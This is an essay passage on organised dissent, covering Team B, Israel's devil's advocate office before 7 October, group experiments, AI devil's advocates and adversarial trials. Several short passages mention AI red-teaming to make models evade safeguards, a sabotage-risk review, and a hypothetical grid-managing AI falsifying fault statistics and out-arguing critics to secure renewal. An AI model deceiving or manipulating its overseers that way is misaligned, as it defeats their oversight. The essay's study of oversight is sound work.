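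A reader who splits the difference to be fair will be misled toward the rival panel's position. Suppose the official analysts' best guess is 300 bombers and the rival panel argues for 500. The midpoint is 400, but the panel would have argued for a high number in any case, and nobody has argued for 150. Adding such a panel shifts the balance of opinion without testing both sides. A sponsor who only wanted to create doubt could use the same method.

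The committee's remedy, a broadly representative panel, would remove the tilt but might also reproduce the cautious consensus the board had complained about. Wallop instead suggested separate teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence. In 1976 that would have required at least one more panel of people who thought the estimates were too alarming, with the same access and the same twelve weeks.

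Team B recommended that a team of outsiders repeat the exercise about every second year, with different members each time, and report directly to the president. Changing the members would not have helped much if the same people had kept choosing them for the same views. President Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977. Other institutions have since tried giving the job of disagreeing to a permanent office.

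## Permanent red teams and devil's advocate offices

Team B worked for a few months and then broke up. A permanent office can build up expertise, keep its access to secret files and object to every assessment instead of one. But it has to work alongside the people it criticises, who may control its staff and budget.

Many such offices go by the name "red team", which covers two different jobs. One is to attack a plan or system to find its flaws, for example by trying to break into an air base or by playing the enemy in a war game. The other is to argue to a decision-maker that an assessment is wrong. A team that walks out of an air base with the commander's laptop has shown that security is poor and doesn't need to persuade him. But someone who argues that a neighbouring country is about to attack can't demonstrate it in advance, and has to convince the decision-maker before the attack happens.

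AI companies' red teams mostly do the first job. They try to make a model do things like explain how to build weapons or evade its safeguards, and when they succeed, they have a record that the developers can try to reproduce. Such a record would help the grid board if the team caught the system falsifying fault statistics, but it would not give the board a case against renewal. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team comes closer to the second job, since in 2025 it reviewed one of the company's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

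### Israel's "on the contrary" office

The best-known devil's advocate office belongs to Israeli military intelligence. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning "on the contrary" (All Israel News, *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*). Israel created the office in the aftermath of the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Israeli analysts had been sure that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. They held to this despite having a report that President Sadat had told his generals a year earlier that Egypt would fight with what it had. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's Research Division, gives this account in a Hebrew essay, *The Perfect Storm* (2025).

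Accounts differ on who proposed the office. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) credits the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the 1973 failure. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists four proposals from the commission, none of them for a devil's advocate. The commission wanted rival centres of analysis outside the army, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. This was a much larger change than adding an office inside military intelligence, and most of the commission's proposals did not last.

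The devil's advocate office in Israeli military intelligence checked the quality of the analysts' work and presented the opposite assessment, especially on whether war was coming. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) described its staff as experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They could write directly to the director of military intelligence and to all the major decision-makers. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody else thought likely. But they belonged to the organisation they criticised, and the senior leaders they wrote to did not have to reply.

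By 2023 the office had shrunk. All Israel News, citing Army Radio, reports that it had two officers, who were authorized to examine only the Research Division's assessments. Hanauer and Connell describe one civilian employee and a few reservists.

### The warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages. Most Israeli leaders and analysts had believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet.

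The head of the devil's advocate unit says he challenged this belief four times in the three weeks before the attack. His account comes from a letter he wrote that December, which Channel 12 reported and The Times of Israel summarised in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes on 21 and 26 September, which he says reached "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". He also made his case in a speech at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment meeting on 26 September, and the next day at a weekly discussion before its director. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw Israel and Saudi Arabia moving towards normal relations and its rival, the Palestinian Authority, showing signs of recovery.

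Hanauer and Connell list the same four warnings, but they take them from The Times of Israel, so their list is not independent confirmation. Kuperwasser, writing after these reports, says it is not known whether the unit published any dissenting view about an attack from Gaza, and that if it did, the view influenced nobody. The officer had an obvious interest in showing that he had warned people, but he named dates and audiences that an inquiry could check.

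Even if his account is accurate, he did not predict the invasion by thousands of fighters. He gave no date or method, and according to a Channel 12 headline that Hanauer and Connell cite, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which would have been much smaller.

Other people had evidence of the invasion itself. In 2022 Israel obtained a detailed Hamas invasion plan, which Israeli intelligence called Jericho Wall. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. Sentries saw people with maps examining the ground by the border fence, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. A senior intelligence officer called the scenario in the sergeant's report "completely imaginary", and a commander threatened one sentry with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense".

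According to Kuperwasser, the sergeant's warnings went to a short list of recipients. The devil's advocate could write to everyone, but the argument he describes did not use her evidence. Senior leaders who read his notes would have found a reason Hamas might attack, but not the signs that it was practising.

### What the inquiries found, and how the office changed

In early 2025, the army published findings from its own inquiries. According to Roll, the belief that Hamas was deterred kept intelligence officers from interpreting the preparations correctly, and they did not use contrary evidence to question that belief. On the night before the attack, they had several warning signs, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. They found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before, according to Ynet News' *There were 5 warning signs the night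 before the Hamas invasion*.

Eyal Zamir, the new chief of staff, then had a committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman review these inquiries. Israel National News reported that the committee concluded army units had held high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if analyzed professionally. The army has published only a small part of the committee's findings, and the committee gave its conclusions about responsibility orally, according to Ynet News' *Between accountability and absurdity*.

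In November 2025 Zamir appointed another former general, Roni Numa, to investigate how the army had handled reports of Hamas's invasion plans since 2018, as Fabian reported in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*. In July 2026 Numa blamed reliance on technology for the failure, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). That September the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who allegedly gave the "completely imaginary" reply (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*).

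Israeli military intelligence had begun to rebuild its devil's advocate unit by early 2025, when All Israel News reported that the unit was growing, that its authority now covered all of military intelligence, and that a brigadier general would lead it. The head of the Research Division held that rank in 2023, so the unit's head would no longer be junior to the officer whose assessments he challenges. Milshtein (2025), in *The operation in Gaza required immediate foresight*, wrote that the unit would become autonomous. He wanted it to start at once by questioning official claims that Israel was close to "absolute victory" in Gaza.

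It is too early to say whether the larger unit works better, and signs from the rest of the organisation are mixed. Intelligence officials told reporters in 2026 that they wanted people to listen to junior soldiers who challenge assumptions. But dozens of serving reservists, including lieutenant colonels, have complained to the State Comptroller that military intelligence stifles dissent and has not reformed, according to Ynet News' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. Milshtein wrote in ynet's *Between Two Debacles* (September 2026) that Israel's understanding of its enemies had not substantially improved.

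### The CIA's Red Cell and the Army's school

The 1973 war also led the CIA's director, William Colby, to propose a devil's advocate for American intelligence. Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* that the proposal produced neither an office nor a required procedure, but he thinks its lessons helped bring about later efforts, including the Red Cell, which the CIA set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

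The Red Cell's analysts wrote short, deliberately speculative papers. Most are secret, but WikiLeaks published two in 2010. In one, the analysts challenged a comfortable assumption by considering what might happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. In the other, they suggested ways to keep up French and German public support for the war in Afghanistan, which looks more like help with selling a policy.

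The two papers do not show whether anyone changed a decision because of them. Devil's advocacy belongs to a wider family of methods called structured analytic techniques. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND study which found that intelligence reports using these techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than other reports did. Broader coverage is useful, especially if the danger is one that nobody has considered, but reports can cover more outcomes without predicting the right one more often.

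The US Army tried to spread the skill of questioning plans instead of keeping it in one office. In 2004 it opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to train officers to do this from within a commander's staff. Students learned, for example, to imagine that a plan had already failed and explain why. They also practised collecting anonymous written comments, so that junior people could disagree safely. The Army closed the school in 2021. Its graduates mostly gave advice in meetings, which makes it hard to tell how many bad plans they stopped or how many good ones they delayed.

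### How such offices fail

Kuperwasser thinks the Israeli unit lost influence largely because its readers knew that it did not necessarily hold the opposing view it presented. They had reason to discount that view, as the case of Team B showed. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given month is 1%. If an office argues every month that an attack is coming, its warning leaves the chance at 1%. If the office is instead free to agree with the analysts, and it warns before eight in ten attacks but in only one in ten quiet months, a warning raises the chance to about 7%.

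An attack would still be unlikely, but a 7% chance might justify simple precautions. One battalion commander said after 7 October that an hour's notice would have let him put local security squads on alert and block the roads. So an office like this should be free to agree with the prevailing view, and should say how confident it is when it disagrees. Hanauer and Connell recommend that all analysts use standard terms for likelihood and confidence, partly because senior officers could easily dismiss warnings that came in many different forms.

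The objector's role cannot be the whole explanation, because people who plainly meant what they said did no better. The sergeant and the sentries believed their warnings. So did Kuperwasser, who published a paper in June 2023 arguing that Israel would suffer far greater harm later if it did not demilitarise Gaza. When he presented this to decision-makers, they told him that every professional body was convinced Hamas was deterred. Experiments on groups can separate the effect of sincerity from the other factors present in Israel that year.

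Lack of staff is easier to fix. Two officers could not test assessments of Gaza, Lebanon and Iran in any depth, so the army has enlarged the unit. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of resources would have persuaded leaders so committed to their view. They may be right, but a larger staff could also have searched for evidence. With enough people to read reports from the Gaza border, the unit might have found the sergeant's warnings and sent them to everyone on its own list.

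An organisation can also make objecting part of everyone's job instead of giving it to a dedicated office. American intelligence had a senior officer for warning until 2011, when the Director of National Intelligence abolished the post on the grounds that all analysts were responsible for warning. Hanauer and Connell report that those analysts get little or no training in warning. Pressure on staff can also weaken objection without any reorganisation. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence officers are learning from dismissals and withdrawn security clearances to keep quiet.

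The usual remedy is to put the rival outside the organisation. Israeli commissions have recommended this repeatedly since 1963, when one proposed an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Roll blames the lack of change mainly on inertia, resistance from military intelligence and politicians' lack of interest. An outside adviser would also have found political leaders hard to persuade in 2023, because much of the mistaken view of Hamas came from them. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' worldviews and political priorities explain whether they question or ignore the warnings they receive.

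Finally, a review can reassure people without testing anything. About two weeks before the attack, the general in charge of Israel's Southern Command asked military intelligence to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. According to Kuperwasser, military intelligence gave the task to the head of the Research Division's Palestinian section instead of the devil's advocate unit. The section head was therefore reviewing his own section's work, and he found no reason to change the assessment.

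One safeguard against this is a duty to answer, and Israeli military intelligence already had a version of it. In 1973, superiors ignored a junior officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, who warned of war. Afterwards, military intelligence required anyone who disagreed with its assessment to circulate a paper called a "different opinion". Kuperwasser believes that such a paper from the sergeant would have reached senior commanders and required a response. Nobody wrote one before 7 October, and even if somebody had, the analysts could have replied in a paragraph that Hamas was deterred.

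Another rule from the same period left less room for that kind of reply. Military intelligence listed enemy actions that would require it to issue a warning even if analysts could explain them in some other way. An objector then does not have to out-argue the analysts at the time, because everyone has already agreed what counts as a reason to act. As far as Kuperwasser knows, military intelligence had stopped using the list long before 2023.

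## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent in groups

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in a 1971 article in Psychology Today. Groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group stop questioning a plan because they want to avoid disunity. In *Group think*, Janis argued that such members have absorbed group norms that incline them to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound, even though they have less reason to fear being punished for objecting. One of his remedies was to assign someone the role of devil's advocate at every meeting. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, criticizes textbooks and the press for presenting the theory as established fact. Assigning a devil's advocate might work even if the theory is wrong, and researchers have tested this remedy separately.

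One objection is that an official dissenter becomes tame. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen*, called this "the domestication of dissenters", which he had watched as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. The escalation continued, but Thomson assumed that Ball felt good for having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good for having given the case against the war a full hearing.

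Ball's dissent was sincere, although his colleagues labelled him a devil's advocate. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2021), he had already urged President Kennedy to remember France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu and stay out of Vietnam. Thomson admits that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner, and one insider's account is not enough to establish how much the label weakened him.

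### Critics, counterplans and consensus

Management researchers have compared ordinary group discussion with two ways of organising disagreement. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a factory. In devil's advocacy, half the group recommends building it and lists the assumptions behind the recommendation, and the other half attacks both without proposing an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the other half starts from opposite assumptions and works out its own full plan, such as buying a competitor's factory. The two halves then debate until they agree. The ordinary discussion groups, called consensus groups, talk the problem through together from the start.

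In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared two forms of organised conflict, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, with consensus in small groups of MBA students working on a business case. Both forms of conflict led to better assumptions and recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

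Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, attributed the advantage to how well each method used the members' abilities. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than the average of their members working alone. Schwenk reviewed the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefits of disagreement break down quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

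Researchers disagree about which form of conflict is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found, contrary to the 1986 experiment, that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though it took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game, found that dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning than either alternative and left participants more satisfied.

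A counterplan has a benefit for the grid board that these experiments did not measure. The rival has to work out how people would run the grid next winter, which gives the board a second estimate of what would happen without the system. If a critic only finds faults in the renewal application, the board has only the system's own estimate.

### Whether the objector means it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters when the arguments stay the same. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other members of her group but that the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot she learned that two of the others agreed with her that compensation should be low. In some groups, person B agreed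 as well. In others, person B argued for high compensation, either as a true opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and recorded whether they were her own or repeated from the others.

The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent did more to make them consider other possibilities. B used the same words in both conditions, so better arguments cannot explain the difference. But the experiment measured what people thought about, and thinking more widely doesn't guarantee a fairer award.

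The usual explanation is that listeners discount arguments they think the speaker does not believe. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist (*Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*) that real disagreement stimulates your own thinking, whereas "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". This seems right but incomplete. A sincere opponent may give way if you answer her well, so her persistence is some reason to think your answer was poor. A role-player will keep objecting however well you answer, so you learn little from her persistence.

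A second experiment suggests that disbelief is only part of the explanation. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), some groups knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position, some knew that he did not, and some knew nothing about his opinion. This time the researchers also counted and rated the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates, including the one known to believe his case. The assigned role therefore seems to weaken an objector even when nobody doubts his sincerity, which fits Thomson's account of Ball.

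Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether dissent reduces groups' tendency to seek out information that supports the option they already favour. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. A real minority prevented one-sided searching more effectively than a devil's advocate did, partly because it affected members' confidence. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that a devil's advocate reduces the bias, but by less than a real minority does, and that the bias is stronger in groups with a directive leader.

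A real minority may also have its own reasons and be more persistent, so this experiment doesn't isolate sincerity as Nemeth's scripts did. But it does show that the advantage of real disagreement extends beyond students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, also ran the older comparison of methods with middle managers who did strategic planning.

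If the grid board wants sincere opposition, it has to find somebody who already disagrees. When all nine members favour renewal, it has to recruit an outsider for his or her opinions. The organisers of Team B recruited this way, and as a result their panel could correct errors in only one direction.

### AI systems as devil's advocates

An AI system could play devil's advocate without risking its standing in the group. People often argue badly for things they do not believe, and *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests that an AI system may not have this difficulty. That would improve the arguments, but in Nemeth's experiments listeners responded differently to identical arguments depending on whether the dissent was assigned or sincere.

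*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with 350 people in 120 groups. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a program called RiskComp. The researchers had left Black defendants with few prior offences out of RiskComp's training data, and its advice on them was poor. Participants first practised on eight cases of kinds included in the training data, and saw RiskComp get six right.

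The devil's advocate was GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. In some groups it argued against RiskComp's prediction, and in others against the group's initial majority. It either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Of the four versions, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout significantly improved accuracy. The gain was at most about 7 percentage points and only just statistically significant. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect.

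These results bear on c and f, the shares of bad and good advice that a rival gets the decider to reject. None of the four versions significantly reduced the groups' acceptance of wrong advice, so there is no firm evidence that c rose. The version that criticised RiskComp only at the start may have made groups accept its correct advice slightly more often. Conditions were also unusually favourable to a rival, because RiskComp was right on only about 56% of the test cases. At that accuracy, a rival helps if c is more than about 1.3 times f, compared with nine times f when the delegate is right nine times in ten.

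The improvement came mainly on the familiar kinds of defendant. The devil's advocate made no reliable difference on the defendants for whom RiskComp's predictions were least accurate, where groups most needed help. Chiang and colleagues suggest this was because the devil's advocate knew RiskComp's prediction but nothing about its training data. Participants in the most accurate condition also gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to the information from their teammates, so a board that chose its procedures by members' ratings would probably drop the most accurate one.

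*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Groups of three chose among candidates for an academic job. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 monitored the chat, summarised it, prompted quiet members, and presented an alternative when everyone seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't told which candidate was best. The correct candidate was chosen by 15 of 46 groups without GPT-5 and by 26 of 46 with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

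It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from dissent, because nobody tested the devil's advocate without the summaries and prompts. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. So the AI may have helped partly by bringing people to agreement, even though a devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement.

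An AI that joins a discussion can also push it in a particular direction. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people work in groups of three to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred. The result supports the worry that a rival advocate would be one more persuader, although these facilitators weren't devil's advocates.

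### Whether listeners can take an AI's dissent as sincere

Lee, Hwang and colleagues came close to testing this by accident in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). They formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and let the seniors decide whether the junior got a bonus. The instructions led the junior to favour a bolder option than the seniors did. In one version, an AI posted its own counterarguments during the discussion. In the other, the junior could also privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

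The juniors liked the AI's own counterarguments, and rated their overall experience 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without an AI. When the AI relayed their objections instead, the rating fell to 2.9 and they felt less safe. Several said that the group had overlooked the points they sent through it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Another said they took the words less seriously because they did not come from a person. The relayed objections were sincere, but the seniors could not know that. Across all the conditions, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference.

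Only twelve juniors used each version. The choices also had no right answer, so the seniors may have lost nothing by ignoring the AI. People do not always dismiss an AI so easily. Pairs in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) said they challenged an AI agent less than they wanted to, and more politely, because their partner was watching. When they consulted it separately, most were less critical of it, and its influence on their later discussion went unnoticed.

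An AI rival could object only when its own analysis supported an objection, like an intelligence office that is allowed to stay quiet. It is unknown whether a board would treat such objections as sincere. A good test would give two sets of groups the same AI objection, telling one set that the AI had been free to agree and the other that it had been instructed to object. None of these experiments made that comparison.

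### Short meetings without a strategic opponent

The domestication Thomson described takes time, and most of these groups met only briefly. Córdova and colleagues used groups of strangers who had to talk for at least five minutes, and Lee and colleagues allowed twenty minutes for each decision. Even over eight cases, some of Chiang and colleagues' groups tired of a repetitive devil's advocate, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A board might also stop listening if the same AI objected every year.

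Also, no one in the experiments had a strong reason to defeat the objector. Nemeth's majority followed a script. RiskComp gave a prediction but no argument for it, so GPT-3.5 could criticise it without facing a reply. The grid system would answer every objection, and argue better than the person or AI that raised it. A devil's advocate who helps a group of honest but mistaken people may help much less against an opponent like that. Court trials and experiments in which two AI systems argue before a judge do include a reply from the other side.

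## Two opposing advocates before a neutral judge

Suppose a farmer sues a factory because she believes its solvent has polluted her well, and the factory blames a petrol station that closed years ago. In an adversarial system, such as those of England and the United States, each side hires a lawyer and usually a chemist, looks for evidence that helps its case and can demand documents from the other. At the trial the farmer's lawyer questions her chemist first. The factory's lawyer then cross-examines him, looking for gaps and contradictions, and the farmer's lawyer may question him again to address them. American lawyers call this last step redirect examination. The factory's witnesses go through the same sequence. The judge decides which evidence the parties may use but does not look for any. If the judge is still undecided at the end, the farmer loses, because she has the burden of proof.

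In an inquisitorial system, common in continental Europe, Latin America and Japan, the judge would choose the witnesses, appoint a chemist and ask most of the questions. The lawyers would suggest inquiries and comment on the results. Real courts mix inquisitorial and adversarial methods, so in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* the legal economist Francesco Parisi treats the choice between them as a matter of degree.

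The adversarial trial deals well with two problems that weakened earlier rivals. The factory cannot choose a feeble lawyer for the farmer, and the judge has to hear both sides before deciding. But each lawyer gains from winning whether or not the client is right, so the two of them may not lead the judge to the truth.

### Keeping the judge undecided

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that opposing advocates keep a judge from deciding too early. A judge who investigates alone needs an early theory of the case to know what to look for. If the file seems to fit a familiar pattern, such as carelessness at a factory, she may interpret all later evidence that way and make up her mind before anyone has properly argued the alternative. Two advocates keep both explanations open until she has heard the best case for each.

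In 1972 the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and Allan Lind, then a graduate student, tested this idea by presenting the same facts in two ways to people who already had a bias about the case. The bias affected verdicts less when two speakers presented the facts, one for each side, than when a single speaker presented everything. This supports Fuller's claim about presentation, but nobody in the one-speaker version investigated anything, so the experiment could not show whether judges who gather evidence close their minds too early.

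Defenders of inquisitorial courts reply that a judge with no client can be neutral without two partisans to balance her. The economist Gordon Tullock argued this with a numerical example, which Zywicki describes in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. Suppose each party pays 45% of the cost of an adversarial trial and the government pays 10%. One party is in the wrong, so 45% of the money goes into misleading the court. If the government instead pays 90% for judges who investigate, and the parties pay 5% each, the share spent on misleading the court falls to 5%.

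Tullock admitted that his faith in European courts was more a feeling than a statistical finding. His arithmetic also depends on a judge searching as hard as a party with something to lose. Zywicki points out that an inquisitorial judge has a monopoly on fact-finding, which makes it hard for an appeal court to tell whether she investigated properly. She may also expect the next defendant to be guilty because most of the earlier ones were. Zywicki thinks nobody knows whether the extra money spent on adversarial trials more often uncovers the truth or obscures it. Since those trials almost certainly cost more, he puts the burden of proof on their defenders.

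### Paying one investigator or two partisans

Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives those defenders an argument about incentives. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to tighten a factory's permit, relax it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for tightening and, independently, evidence for relaxing. Searching for either kind takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. If only one search succeeds, the regulator acts on the result. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the permit stays as it is, as it does when both fail.

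The regulator cannot measure effort and can tie pay only to the decision because, as *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains, decisions are easier to verify than information. If a single investigator gets a bonus whenever the permit changes, and x is 0.3, her first search raises the chance of a change from zero to 30%. Her second raises it only to 2x(1 − x), or 42%, because it sometimes cancels the first. She will do the second search only if the bonus is at least K/0.12, or about 8.3K, so the regulator should expect to pay 3.5K for work that costs 2K. If x is one half or more, no bonus will get her to do both searches. Rewarding her for an unchanged permit doesn't help, since she could earn that reward without searching.

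The regulator could instead hire two advocates and pay one only if the permit gets tighter and the other only if it gets looser. An advocate who searches wins with probability x(1 − x), or 21%, and one who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of K/0.21, about 4.8K, is enough to make each of them search. The regulator expects to pay 2K in total, equal to the cost of the two searches. *Partisan Advocates* extends the comparison to contracts that can also reward the information itself, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

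This arrangement can fail if one advocate finds evidence early. The most the other can then achieve is an unchanged permit, and Beniers and colleagues show that she will stop searching unless the regulator pays her for that result too. They suggest letting one side go first and then setting the second advocate's reward based on what the first has found, although this slows decisions. The grid board could do the same by hearing the system's application and then offering a rival a bonus for evidence that defeats it.

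The bonus is safe in the model because nobody can forge evidence. A rival who finds nothing has nothing to present, so she can't talk the board out of a sound proposal. Real advocates can select and exaggerate, which worried Tullock. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study part of this problem. They find that an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision-maker's has more reason to look for information but reveals less of what she finds. They still think it best to pick an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat.

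### What silence reveals

Advocates who present evidence selectively may be less dangerous if the judge can draw conclusions from what they leave out. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares a judge who investigates with one who listens to two opposing parties, and assumes that the investigating judge is on average as well informed as the parties. Shin still finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, because the judge can place the burden of proof where it is most useful.

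In a simplified version of the polluted well case, the factory is as likely to be guilty as innocent. It owns the tanks and the records, so it has a 90% chance of holding proof of what happened, while the farmer has a 30% chance. Each side produces its proof only if the proof helps its case. If the factory is innocent, only the factory would produce proof, so both sides stay silent 10% of the time. If it is guilty, only the farmer would, so both stay silent 70% of the time. When both stay silent, there is therefore an 87.5% chance that the factory is guilty, so the judge should put the burden of proof on the factory and find for the farmer.

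A judge who follows this rule is wrong only when an innocent factory cannot prove its innocence, which happens in 5% of cases. An investigating judge who finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, and guesses otherwise is wrong in 20% of cases. In this simple version, the advantage comes entirely from the difference between the parties. If each had a 60% chance of holding proof, the judge would learn nothing from their silence, and both kinds of judge would be wrong equally often.

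The grid board's delegate is a more extreme version of the factory case. The board could rule that any claim the system doesn't support with data counts against it. But to apply the rule well, the board would have to know what data the system should have.

People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. In a laboratory experiment that Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues published in 2000, a referee decided disputes between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong". In the adversarial version, the parties developed and presented the facts while the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) examines the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Referees did not reason as Shin's model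 assumes. Adversarial referees were more inclined than inquisitorial referees to split the money equally, and in these cases they were less accurate.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found a similar weakness. People who judged quality from what a seller chose to disclose were not suspicious enough of missing information. These people improved slowly when the researchers told them after each round what the seller had held back. A board that votes once a year and rarely learns what it missed would get very little of this practice.

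### Who can find a hidden fact

Block and Parker's larger experiment also measured how often the damaging fact came out. When only Mr. Wrong knew about it, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and produced more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. This is probably because Mr. Right had more motive than the referee to expose the fact, but didn't know what to ask without a clue.

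The adversarial method therefore works only if the rival has access to the relevant information. A rival who sees only the grid system's annual report is in the same position as Mr. Right without a clue, and the board might do better to hire an investigator with the power to question the system and inspect its logs.

Cross-examination is the traditional way for a party to follow up a clue. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though he added that a lawyer can use it to make truth look like falsehood. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models both possibilities. In the model, a party cannot lie outright but can produce one piece of evidence and hide another. The cross-examiner tries to persuade the judge that the party has hidden something.

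Suppose 100 parties each produce a favourable document, and 30 of them are hiding a second document that shows they should lose. The other 70 deserve to win. If the judge believes all 100 parties, 30 of the decisions will be wrong. Cross-examination might expose 24 of the 30 but also make 24 honest parties look evasive. The judge would then wrongly believe 6 parties and wrongly reject 24, which is still 30 wrong decisions.

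Fluet and Lanzi show that we should expect this from a cross-examiner who wants to win. He picks questions that make as many witnesses as possible look bad, stopping only where the judge would no longer be swayed. Parties who foresee this have less reason to gather evidence, so decisions get worse overall. Redirect examination repairs much of the damage. If it rescued 18 of the 24 honest parties and 6 of the 24 dishonest ones, the judge's mistakes would fall from 30 to 18. But parties would still have less reason to gather evidence, so even the full procedure does not always improve decisions.

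A persuasive grid system could make an honest engineer sound confused under cross-examination. If the board lets the system question the rival's witnesses, it should let the rival question them again afterwards.

### How advocates change the evidence

The judge's decision also depends on how much evidence each side looks for and how much of it she sees. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students play lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked down another, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the question was whether the stabbing was self-defence. The students bought facts with points, and each fact took more points than the last. They then chose which facts to send to the judge. Half had to help a client and believed their pay depended partly on the verdict.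 The others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled how many of the facts favoured each side.

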